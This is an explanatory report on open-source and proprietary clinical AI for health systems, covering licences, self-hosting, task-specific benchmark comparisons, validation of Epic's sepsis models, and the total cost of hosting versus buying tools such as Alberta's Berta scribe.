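# Open-source and proprietary clinical AI: cost, maintenance and governance when health systems host their own

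## What open-source clinical AI is and what self-hosting involves

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to help staff diagnose patients, treat them or document their care. A risk score, for instance, uses entries in the electronic health record (EHR) to estimate the chance that a patient will develop sepsis on the ward or be readmitted after discharge. An imaging model marks or measures what a scan shows. A note-drafting tool, or ambient scribe, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to correct. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks, 55% to help interpret images and 73% to draft notes.

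A hospital can buy a clinical AI tool from a company or run openly licensed software on machines it controls. Open-source software carries a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. "Open-weight" is a looser term. It means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, often without the training data and sometimes with limits on use. Many writers don't distinguish the two. For example, in *Making shiny objects illuminating*, an editorial on language models in US health systems, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025) call Meta's Llama open-source, although Meta restricts who may use some versions of it. The terms of a proprietary tool leave its owner in control of the code or weights. Self-hosting means running software on servers, or in a private cloud account, that the health system controls and must operate.

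In software development, the upstream is the original project from which a hospital takes its copy and updates. A maintainer is a person or organisation that reviews changes, fixes faults and publishes releases for the project. A fork is a separately developed copy that no longer follows every upstream change. Forks are common in this field. For example, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues built PACS-AI, which runs imaging models inside a hospital, as a fork of the free image viewer OHIF (*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, 2026).

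### The parts of a clinical AI system

When people call a clinical AI system "open", they usually mean only some of its parts. University Hospital Basel's *TotalSegmentator*, an imaging model that outlines 117 anatomical structures on a CT scan, is a convenient example to examine part by part.

The application code prepares the scan, passes it to the model and writes out the result. Basel publishes this code, which builds heavily on another public project, nnU-Net. The model weights are the numbers produced by training, and the code is useless without them. The program normally downloads them automatically. Most are free for any use, but commercial users need a paid licence for certain tasks, including high-resolution heart chambers, limb bones, and fat and muscle.

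The training data are the scans, with outlines, from which the model learned. Anyone can download a large part of them, covering 1,228 people for CT and 298 for magnetic resonance (MR) imaging. This unusual access lets a hospital check whether the training patients resemble its own.

The model runs on a Python installation with a deep-learning library such as PyTorch. Basel also packages this software as a container, which bundles the program with everything it depends on. Kadoury and colleagues saw the same model give inconsistent results under different versions of PyTorch because some versions process images differently.

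The last part is the link to the hospital's systems. TotalSegmentator takes a file or a folder of images and writes files back, so a hospital that wants the outlines to appear beside the scan in its picture archive (PACS) has to connect the two. It can do this with open software such as the image server Orthanc or a commercial product such as Aidoc's aiOS.

A note-drafting tool has the same parts but uses two models, a speech recogniser and a large language model, instead of one. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes a note-drafting tool whose code is public and whose models the hospital chooses. The examples below, from both kinds of tool, show that each part can be open or closed independently of the others.

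| Part | Open example | Closed example |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Berta's public release | The version of Berta that Alberta Health Services runs |
| Model weights | TotalSegmentator's main CT and MR tasks | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Training data | TotalSegmentator's CT and MR datasets | The data behind GPT-4o |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM, an engine for language models | Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service |
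| Link to record or archive | Orthanc with the OHIF viewer | Aidoc's aiOS |

What a hospital gains from open-source AI depends on which parts are open. It can find and fix faults if it has the code. If it has the weights, it can keep one version running unchanged for as long as it likes, or train the model further on data from local patients. The hospital can learn little from either about whose data the model was originally trained on.

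### Licensing and hosting are separate choices

A tool's license determines what a hospital may do with it, and hosting determines whose machines the patient data pass through and who has to repair the tool when it fails. Open and proprietary tools are each available in self-hosted and externally hosted forms. People often conflate licensing with hosting because, as Zhang and colleagues note, proprietary language models typically come as cloud subscriptions with usage charges, while a hospital can run an open model on its own premises or in the cloud.

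PACS-AI is open, self-hosted and installed at six Canadian institutions. *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* describes how researchers ran their model in a working radiology department, using the publicly available MONAI Deploy Express on a dedicated server.

Open-source software can also run on someone else's machines. TotalSegmentator's makers offer it online so that users can try it without installing anything. The online version is a demonstration rather than a clinical service, and Basel states that the software is not a medical device. A company selling access to an open model would use the same arrangement.

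Commercial scribes from firms such as Abridge and Ambience Healthcare are familiar examples of proprietary, vendor-hosted clinical AI. Vaid and colleagues describe such products as opaque systems that process clinical data on infrastructure the vendor controls.

The combination that people tend to forget is proprietary and self-hosted. Alberta Health Services, the public health system of a Canadian province, used Berta as the template for a scribe whose code it keeps closed. It runs that scribe on its own infrastructure, with notes written by GPT-4o in a private cloud, and all audio and text stay behind its firewall. Here the hospital system has local control of its data without an open licence on the application or on the language model. (Even this example is impure, since the speech recognition uses WhisperX, which is open-source.)

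Most hospitals will probably encounter systems that combine open-source and proprietary parts. The public release of Berta, an open-source scribe, can use a language model on a local engine or send the transcript to OpenAI's commercial service. A hospital that chooses OpenAI's service runs the open-source application on its own server, but the model is closed and runs on OpenAI's servers. Saying "we self-host an open-source scribe" would then describe only the application, while the privacy question depends on the model. A hospital therefore has to ask about the licence and location of each part separately.

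### What the licences permit

Open-source licences differ mainly in the conditions they place on people who redistribute the software. The reference page *Licenses* sorts the common ones by number of conditions. Apache 2.0 is among the more permissive. Anyone may change the code and distribute the result under other terms, without the source, so long as they keep the copyright and licence notices and mark their changes. Contributors also grant users their patent rights. A company can therefore build a proprietary product on Apache-licensed code.

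Under the Mozilla Public License (MPL) 2.0, anyone who distributes a modified version must publish the source of the files that contain MPL code, but can keep new files of their own closed. The GNU General Public License (GPL) extends this requirement to all software based on the GPL code. Mozilla's *MPL 2.0 FAQ* therefore places the MPL between the more permissive Apache license and the GNU family.

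These sharing duties affect hospitals less than they might expect. Mozilla explains that an organisation can use software, change it and share it internally without having to publish anything, and that free and open-source licences in general guarantee this freedom. But Mozilla counts delivery of a copy to another person or entity as distribution, so a health system that gives its modified version to a separately owned clinic may well have distributed it. The Affero GPL (AGPL), a stricter relative of the GPL, requires anyone who offers a modified version as a service over a network to make the complete source available. A hospital that adapts AGPL software for a patient portal would need to check this requirement before launch.

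Model owners often write their own terms for the weights. MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, falls under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, although the accompanying code is under Apache 2.0. Anyone who copies or distributes the weights must seek authorisation from the health regulator where that applies, and nobody may use them in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Google reserves the right to restrict use, remotely or otherwise, where it reasonably believes a user has broken the terms. It may also end the agreement for a breach, or if it reasonably decides that a regulator is likely to consider it the manufacturer because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy of the model, including models derived from it. Google could hardly enforce this remotely on a server with no outside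 connection, but the hospital would still have to delete the copies. Developers have used MedGemma despite these terms, and Google's *Real-world clinical applications* lists an offline deployment for health workers in rural Uganda.

Other custom terms depend on who the user is. Under its policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, Meta withholds rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from EU-based companies and individuals. Customers in the EU may still use a product that a non-EU company has built on them. On that reading, a hospital in Lyon could buy a tool containing the model but could not host the model itself, contrary to what "open" suggests. TotalSegmentator's restrictions depend on what it is used for. In the forum thread *TotalSegmentator v2*, its developer confirmed that commercial users must buy a licence for the restricted tasks, and another participant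 noted that the licence also forbids training new models on the output of those tasks. A hospital that bills for scans should confirm with the licensor whether its use is commercial.

Nearly all of these licences disclaim warranty and liability, including every open-source licence on the *Licenses* page. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) supplies the software "as is", without warranties of any kind, and Carnegie Mellon University describes such disclaimers as usual across a longer list of licences. For its medical models, Google also requires users to cover its losses if their use of the models injures someone. An open licence doesn't include support either, but a hospital can buy it separately, because companies may sell support or a warranty for open software on their own account. Under the MPL, for example, a firm that offers a warranty must make clear that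 it alone is responsible for it.

### Where US hospitals get their models

The best figures on where hospitals get their AI come from Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the American Hospital Association's 2025 information technology survey. The survey went to the chief executives of 6,175 hospitals between April and October 2025, with a request that the person who knew most about health IT answer it. Of the non-federal acute care hospitals, 2,351 (55%) replied. The analysis covers the 2,203 with complete answers, weighted to represent hospitals nationally. About 69% used predictive AI, such as risk scores, and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text. Hospitals that used AI were asked who had developed their tools and could select more than one source.

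| Hospitals using | EHR vendor | Third party | Self-developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative AI | 61% | 85% | 29% |
| Either kind | 75% | 88% | 51% |

Half of hospitals that use AI report having self-developed tools. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly reflects changes to commercially available models, such as writing prompts for them, rather than extensive local engineering.

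Self-developed AI is also more common in certain kinds of hospitals. With other characteristics held constant, members of a multi-hospital system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to report self-developed predictive AI, and 23 points more likely to report self-developed generative AI. Some of that gap may arise because every hospital in a system counts a central team's work as its own. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 15 points more likely to self-develop predictive AI and 9 points more likely to self-develop generative AI. Compared with hospitals of under 100 beds, the largest were 16 points more likely to have self-developed generative AI and medium-sized ones 8 points, but for predictive AI the differences by size were too small to tell from chance. Hospitals using Epic, the leading EHR, were much more likely to use their EHR vendor's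 AI, but showed no clear difference in whether they developed their own.

A self-developed tool is not necessarily open source. A hospital that writes its own prompts for GPT-4o could reasonably answer "self-developed", even though the model is entirely OpenAI's. One that installs TotalSegmentator unchanged would more likely answer "third party". The questionnaire also offered "public domain" as a source, but the published results don't include its share or show where the tools run. The number of US hospitals that host open clinical AI is therefore unknown, though the pattern for self-development suggests that it is mostly larger, richer groups that have the staff and money to do so.

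### The work that moves to the hospital

*Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how commercial suppliers of imaging AI typically rely on a hospital's imaging informatics team to help connect and deploy the product. A hospital that hosts its own tool must also do the supplier's share of the work or pay someone else to do it. It has to provide the hardware (each PACS-AI site needs access to graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory) and connect the tool to its network, archive and record. It has to install the software, fix it when it breaks and train the clinicians who use it. Before clinicians see any output, the hospital should test the model by silent running, which means running it on live cases without showing the results to those treating the patients. Afterwards it has to watch for drift, a change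 in patients, equipment, records or practice that can make the model less accurate over time, and carry out revalidation, a fresh test whenever the tool or its setting has changed. Security work includes access controls, audit logs, prompt updates and a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components. Kadoury and colleagues state that neither self-hosting nor an open licence removes any privacy, cybersecurity, ethical or regulatory obligation. Medical software that a hospital makes or modifies for its own use may count as an in-house device, the regulatory term for a medical device of that kind. The total cost of ownership is the cost of all this work and equipment over the life of the tool, including its replacement.

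## Comparing open and proprietary tools on the clinical task

An open model may match a proprietary one at labelling radiology reports but fall well short of it at choosing the right scan. A hospital therefore learns little from general rankings and has to compare candidates on the job it wants done. The hospital should settle the task, the reference standard (the answers that count as correct), the error rates it will accept and the hardware the tool must run on before anyone looks at a score. A team that settles these afterwards can easily end up choosing terms that favour the tool it already prefers.

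### What to settle before looking at scores

The task should be narrow enough to check. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* describes a system that recommends when patients should return after doctors remove polyps from the bowel. Small open-weight models only extract the findings from the endoscopy and pathology reports, and fixed rules based on the guidelines then produce the recommendation. A hospital can test the two parts separately and update the rules without changing the model.

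Preparing the reference standard takes more work than people expect. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared models on inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals. Two physicians from the relevant specialty first reviewed each admission diagnosis and corrected it if both found the same error. The team also dropped 3 of the 50 admission notes because they were too ambiguous to support a diagnosis. These steps make the comparison fair, but also easier than work on a ward, where clinicians still have to handle ambiguous notes.

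The usual measures of error are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Raising one usually lowers the other. The hospital should write down the lowest sensitivity it would accept and the number of false alarms its staff can handle. For generated text, it should separate errors that could harm a patient from harmless ones.

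Hardware limits which open models a hospital can consider. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) considered only open models of up to 24 billion parameters, because Lausanne University Hospital could not send patient data to outside services and they had three older graphics cards with 72 GB of memory in total. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* set a tighter limit by requiring that each model be trainable on one consumer graphics card. Even that is more than most UK hospitals are likely to have.

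### How the gap varies with the task

Privacy rules have shaped the published comparisons, because testing a proprietary model generally means sending text to its owner's servers. Two teams at University Hospital Bonn sent reports and requests that radiologists had written for the purpose. Xu and colleagues used real patient records and tested no proprietary model. Yang and colleagues, however, gave open and proprietary models the same de-identified records.

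Open models have come closest to proprietary ones in information extraction, which means turning free text into defined fields. In *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026) judge that proprietary models achieve high accuracy after little tuning and keep more reliably to a required output format, while open models offer local control and are easier to audit. They recommend combining the two. These judgements are qualitative and rest partly on models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

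Open models have matched proprietary ones in accuracy on at least one tightly defined extraction task. *Who labels best?* compared ways of labelling structured CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of true items found with the share of reported items that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The best open-weight models and the best GPT-4 variants both scored 0.98, compared with 0.92 for eight radiologists and 0.81 for a rule-based program. Open models took a median of 8.1 hours to label the whole set, and proprietary models took 5.2. The best arrangement ran the rule-based program first and used a language model only for the fields where the program failed. It took one hour and was 99.8% accurate.

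Small models did much worse on Lausanne's ordinary French records. Xu and colleagues gave six of them instructions without worked examples. In the easiest test, they hid two invented sentences about a purple dinosaur in discharge letters and asked what colour it was. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.998. But the best overall F1 was only 0.34 for finding names, dates and other identifying details in 3,687 documents. Five of the six models scored zero on names, and one returned "John Doe" for every sample. The best score for finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters was 0.35.

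The model that scored highest on identifying details was also open, so these results don't count against open models as a class. It was CamemBERT, a small public language model for French, which the Lausanne team had earlier trained on 3,010 of the hospital's own annotated documents, and it scored 0.94. For a hospital with labelled records, training a small model for one job may well be a better use of modest hardware than prompting a general one. The general models were also from early 2025 or before, and Xu and colleagues expect that examples in the prompt would have improved their results.

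In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026) had three models from mid-2024 simplify 60 fictional German reports for patients. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's service, while Llama-3-70b and Mixtral-8x22B ran on a hospital server with eight 80 GB graphics cards. Twenty-one laypeople, who didn't know which model had written what, rated how understandable each version was on a scale of 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.5, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o's versions, 4.3 for Llama's and 4.1 for Mixtral's.

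Two radiologists then looked for errors that could harm a patient, such as calling liver metastases a primary liver cancer. They found none in GPT-4o's 60 reports, but 5 of Llama's reports and 6 of Mixtral's contained at least one. Asking only patients would have shown almost no difference between GPT-4o and Llama. Zero errors in 60 reports is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so a clinician would have to check GPT-4o's output as well as that of the other two models.

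The gap between open and proprietary models was widest where the model had to make a judgement. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, tested models on 100 imaging requests modelled on real ones, including abbreviations and typing errors. Each model had to choose the type of scan, the body region, the contrast phase and the urgency. GPT-5-Thinking got all four right in 76% of cases, compared with 41% for the best open models, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, and 80% for a third-year radiology resident. The open models were mostly good at choosing the scan and the region, but many of their errors were on urgency.

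The closed models' scores depended on the answer format. When Bahaaeldin and colleagues required the models to fill in a fixed, machine-readable form, GPT-5-Thinking fell to 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 53% to 66%, while the open models' scores hardly changed. A hospital that wants answers to pass straight into its scheduling system needs the fixed form, where the closed models led by 25 points instead of 35. If it had chosen by the free-text scores, it would also have bought a closed model that was not the best at filling in the form.

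Medical models were not reliably better than general-purpose ones at either hospital. In Bonn, Google's MedGemma got fewer requests fully right than the two general-purpose open models. In Lausanne, the Meditron models, which developers had trained further on medical text, often did worse than general ones. In one translation test of 20 letters, clinicians found invented content in 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's translations and in none of those by the general-purpose Mistral-Small.

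### Difficult diagnoses since 2025

A much-cited result in favour of open models is now dated. In March 2025, researchers led by Harvard Medical School reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had performed on par with GPT-4 on 92 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Arjun Manrai, the senior author, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Open-Source AI Tools Show Promise in Comparative Study* (2025) that, to his team's knowledge, no open model had previously matched GPT-4 on such cases, as judged by physicians.

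By then GPT-4 was no longer the best closed model. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) had tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before it answers. On 70 NEJM cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

Open models then gained the same kind of reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o each diagnosed 30 of 47 patients correctly (64%). They also tied at 97.7% on extracting facts from discharge summaries, while GPT-4o was slightly ahead on summarising (87.5% to 83.5%) and on drawing inferences (87% to 85%). With only 47 patients, each model's true diagnostic accuracy could be from about 50% to 76%, so one could be considerably more accurate than the other. The team also translated the records into English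 and used DeepSeek's own online service rather than a hospital's server.

*Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a scoping review, counted 283 comparisons between DeepSeek and other language models. DeepSeek did better in 126 and worse in 73, and the other 84 had no clear winner. Only about 7% of the evidence met high methodological standards, so these counts only weakly support a general claim of parity. Both open and proprietary reasoning models also make mistakes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardised cases during 2025 and found that they often handled the diagnostic process badly. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the models in these studies.

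### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

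The UK AI Security Institute published a similar figure in July 2026, but for hacking skills, not medicine. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and warned readers not to infer anything about other capabilities. Estimates vary with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

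The gap at a particular hospital may be much larger than any of these, because they all describe the best open models, which many hospitals can't run. The open models in Bonn's protocol test needed a server with eight 80 GB cards, nearly nine times the memory that Lausanne had. But a lag of a few months doesn't matter if an older model already does the task well enough, as with the embolism reports.

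### Why a published score may not transfer

Test questions often differ from clinical work. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark built on NEJM cases, concedes that these cases overrepresent unusual and difficult illness and leave out the time pressure and incomplete records of ordinary practice. Models may also have been trained on these public cases, so they could be recalling the correct answers. Exam scores have similar limits. In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open models on 326,100 questions, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on the US licensing exam. But 99.9% of the questions were in Chinese, and Bi and colleagues say that exam results do not show readiness for the clinic.

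Proprietary products have the same problem. The best-known example is Epic's sepsis product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used and which recalculated each inpatient's risk every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 past hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

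Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At the alert threshold Michigan studied, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) while raising alerts on 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

The reference standard explains much of the difference. As Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. A model trained on such data can score well by recognising what staff have already noticed. Michigan used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong,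 but the two analyses measured different things, and hospitals could use only Michigan's to judge whether the alerts would help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on local records, using a definition of sepsis based on an international consensus. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site.

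The newer version still performed very differently from site to site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from another site could have worked badly. At that sensitivity, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model also gave no reliable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis. Epic reported in August 2025, four years after Michigan's findings, that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

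### A retrospective test on 1,000 past cases

A hospital can learn much about how open and proprietary tools compare by testing them on its own archived cases before it commits to one. For example, a hospital that wants software to flag CT scans showing a pulmonary embolism could take 1,000 consecutive past scans, to reflect its usual mix of patients, and have two radiologists label them without seeing any tool's output. It would set the alert threshold using other scans, then run every candidate, open or proprietary, on the same 1,000.

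If 100 of 1,000 patients scanned have an embolism, a candidate tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% finds 80 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 patients without one, so 47% of its 170 alerts are correct. The second column below shows the results for the same tool in a department where 2% of scans show an embolism.

| Result per 1,000 scans | 10% have an embolism | 2% have an embolism |
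|---|---|---|
| Found | 80 | 16 |
| Missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Sensitivity, 95% interval | 71% to 87% | 58% to 92% |

The tool is equally accurate in both departments, but staff in the second would soon learn that six out of seven alerts are false.

The last row shows how uncertain the measured sensitivity is. It depends on the number of patients with the condition and not on the 1,000. If *p* is the measured sensitivity, *n* the number of patients with an embolism and *z* is 1.96, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval as:

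(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, the interval is 71.1% to 86.7%. Bahaaeldin and colleagues used the same method and got the same interval for their third-year resident, who got 80 of 100 requests right. Specificity is calculated from 900 patients, so its interval is much narrower, at 88% to 92%.

If the hospital had set a minimum sensitivity of 75%, this test would not show whether the tool met it, because the true figure could be as low as 71%. To raise the lower end of the interval to 75%, the hospital would need about 290 patients with an embolism, which means roughly 2,900 scans. It could reduce the work by adding known embolism cases to the sample, but it would then have to recalculate the share of correct alerts using the real embolism rate of 10%.

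The same caution applies to choosing between two tools. A proprietary product might find 88 of 100 embolisms and the open tool 80. Because both read the same scans, only their disagreements matter for the comparison. Suppose the proprietary product caught 12 embolisms that the open tool missed, and the open tool caught 4 that the proprietary product missed. Two equally sensitive tools would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the hospital would have a reason to prefer the proprietary product, but not proof that it is more sensitive. The hospital should also review each of the 20 scans the open tool missed, since missing 20 tiny clots and missing 20 large ones call for different decisions. Xu and colleagues make this kind of failure analysis the last step of the testing protocol they recommend to other hospitals. A tool that passes would then go on to silent running.

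### What open and closed access add to the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. A hospital that holds the model's weights can keep using that version. With a proprietary service, the owner decides when to retire a version, and the hospital may then have to repeat its test on the replacement.

Holding the weights also makes results easier to repeat. Xu and colleagues fixed their prompts and had each model always choose the most probable next word, which removed chance from the answers. If a hospital does this and also freezes the surrounding software, it can run the same 1,000 cases after an update and attribute any difference to it.

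Inspecting a model can help explain its failures. The Lausanne team traced Meditron3-Phi4's bad translations to its medical training, which had cut its output to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). They also suspected that safety training caused the "John Doe" answers, but they couldn't confirm it without a copy of the model from before that training. Measuring a model's accuracy doesn't require access to its internals. The Michigan team exposed the Epic model's weakness using only its scores and the patients' records. Singh nevertheless called for more open-source models, which outsiders can easily validate and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

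Closed products may come with regulatory clearance for a stated use, which a downloaded open model normally lacks. Their developers also host the models and provide support. Healthcare Innovation reported in 2025 that closed models had so far been easier to connect to health records. Closed models may also perform better on harder tasks.

Vendors may also supply their own test results, but these vary in reliability. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model greatly overstated how well it performed at Michigan. For the second version, Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and Wong and colleagues independently found similar results. A buyer can ask the vendor which version it tested, how it defined a case and whether it counted alerts that came after staff had acted.

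## Working out the full cost of hosting and of buying

When two tools are both good enough for the job, a hospital can compare their costs fairly by working out the total cost of ownership of each, counting the same items for both. Quoted prices can mislead. Alberta's health service runs its own scribe for under $30 per physician per month, while commercial scribes cost from $99 to more than $600, but the Alberta figure excludes salaries. (Amounts are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.)

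### What to count

Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, an analysis from Dartmouth, advise health systems to count vendor payments, infrastructure, engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight, along with any patient data they hand over. Spelled out for the two options, the list looks roughly like this:

| Cost | Hosting an open tool | Buying a vendor-hosted product |
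|---|---|---|
| Licence or usage | Often nothing, unless the tool calls a commercial model | Subscription, or a charge per token, session or scan |
| Computing | Servers or cloud rental, storage, power and cooling | Mostly within the vendor's price |
| Integration | The hospital's engineers build the link to the record or archive | The vendor supplies a link and the hospital's analysts set it up |
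| Testing | Local test, silent running, revalidation | The same, with the vendor's results as a starting point |
| Security | Review and patching of the whole system | Review of the vendor and of the connection to it |
| User support | Training, help desk and fault repair | Training and help desk; the vendor repairs its product |
| Oversight | Committee time, audits, error reports | The same |
| Upgrades | Staff install and retest each one | The vendor installs; staff still retest |
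| Replacement | New hardware, and the move to another tool | The move to another vendor |

A vendor takes over most of the computing and part of the integration, security and upgrade work, but the hospital remains responsible for testing and oversight whether it hosts or buys. A hospital that hosts may also choose to help fund the upstream project, and one that keeps its own fork has to pay someone to merge upstream changes into it.

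Much of this work never appears on an invoice. Duke University Health System built Scout, a tool that searches a patient's record and answers clinicians' questions with citations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a security and governance review that took the first four months of 2026. Among other things, Duke's developers had to change the audit logs so that others could verify them independently. Clinicians then had to take a course of about 11 minutes before using Scout. The 3,258 who had finished it by late September spent about 600 hours on it in total.

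Natarajan and colleagues warn that a low price may come with a right for the vendor to use the hospital's clinical data to train and market new models without sharing the profits. A buyer should put at least a rough value on that right before deciding that the product is cheap.

### How vendors charge

Vendors of commercial language models usually charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. Natarajan and colleagues compare this to an electricity bill, but a token isn't a standard unit like a kilowatt-hour. Spanish text took 1.57 times as many tokens as the same text in English under one OpenAI tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and 1.33 times as many under another. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients therefore pays more for the same content, and its bill can change with the tokenizer even if the price per token doesn't.

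The design of a request can matter more than the price. In a cost simulation that Natarajan and colleagues cite, a clinical note took 450 tokens and a question about it took 10. Sending the note again with each of 50 questions uses 23,000 tokens, while sending it once with all 50 uses 950. The measured saving was smaller, up to seventeen-fold, presumably because the answers use tokens too. The length of record searched also affected costs at Duke, where Scout's median cost per task was $0.13 for the last 30 days of a patient's record and $1.51 for the whole record. Duke replaced the whole-record option with a two-year limit.

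Some vendors charge by the session. Microsoft does this for Dragon Copilot, its scribe formerly called DAX, although it also sells it as a plain subscription. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot licensing guidance* (2026) sets a price of $0.25 per "AI-Assisted Session", on top of a monthly licence. One session charge covers several AI features. An outpatient visit often corresponds to one session, but an inpatient stay may need several. Each licence includes 10 sessions a month, which all of the organisation's users share and which lapse if unused.

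These terms had changed substantially within a year. The May 2025 version of Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot licensing guidance* listed a drafted note at $3, with another $0.30 for a visit summary and $0.50 for a set of draft orders. For a clinician with 300 outpatient visits a month, notes alone would have cost $900, compared with about $73 under the 2026 rates, plus the licence in both cases. Microsoft also cut the list price of its all-inclusive licence from May 2026. A hospital that had justified hosting its own scribe on the 2025 prices would have had to redo the comparison. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that contracts convert the vendor's billing unit into one the hospital budgets by, such as a visit, and require notice when the price or the unit's definition changes.

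With a subscription, the hospital pays a fixed fee per user or for the whole organisation. The bill is predictable, but the hospital also pays for people who never use the tool.

Local hosting has no charge per use, but the health system must buy equipment and pay staff to patch the server, retest the model and eventually replace both. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* is right that open models have no usage fees, but these continuing costs contradict its claim that they need only a one-time investment. The price of the equipment varies widely with the model. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that the graphics cards cost $15,000 for Llama-3.3-70B (one card), $60,000 for Qwen3-235B (four cards) and $240,000 for Kimi-K2 (sixteen cards).

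A single tool can bring both kinds of cost. Duke employs the developers who built and run Scout, and also pays for every token that the commercial models behind the tool use.

### What Alberta's scribe cost

The Alberta case is the best-known argument that hosting is cheap, and *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check it. A team from the University of Alberta and Alberta Health Services (AHS) did the core development between March and November 2024. One full-time and one part-time machine learning engineer spent about 13 person-months on it, and emergency physicians met the engineers for an hour every week. The team had to rebuild the user interface because the first prototype didn't handle long recordings reliably. A two-year grant of CAD $1 million (about US $730,000) supported the project.

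In the pilot, from November 2024 to July 2025, 197 emergency physicians used the scribe for 21,548 sessions. They were 13% of the emergency physicians at AHS and were registered as working at 105 hospitals and other facilities. Monthly use rose from 675 sessions to 5,463. AHS then opened the scribe to other departments, including primary care and paediatrics, and by August 2026 clinicians were recording about 25,000 sessions a month. About 1,700 people had registered by then, of whom 738 had used it in the previous 30 days. Registrations reached about 2,000 by the end of September.

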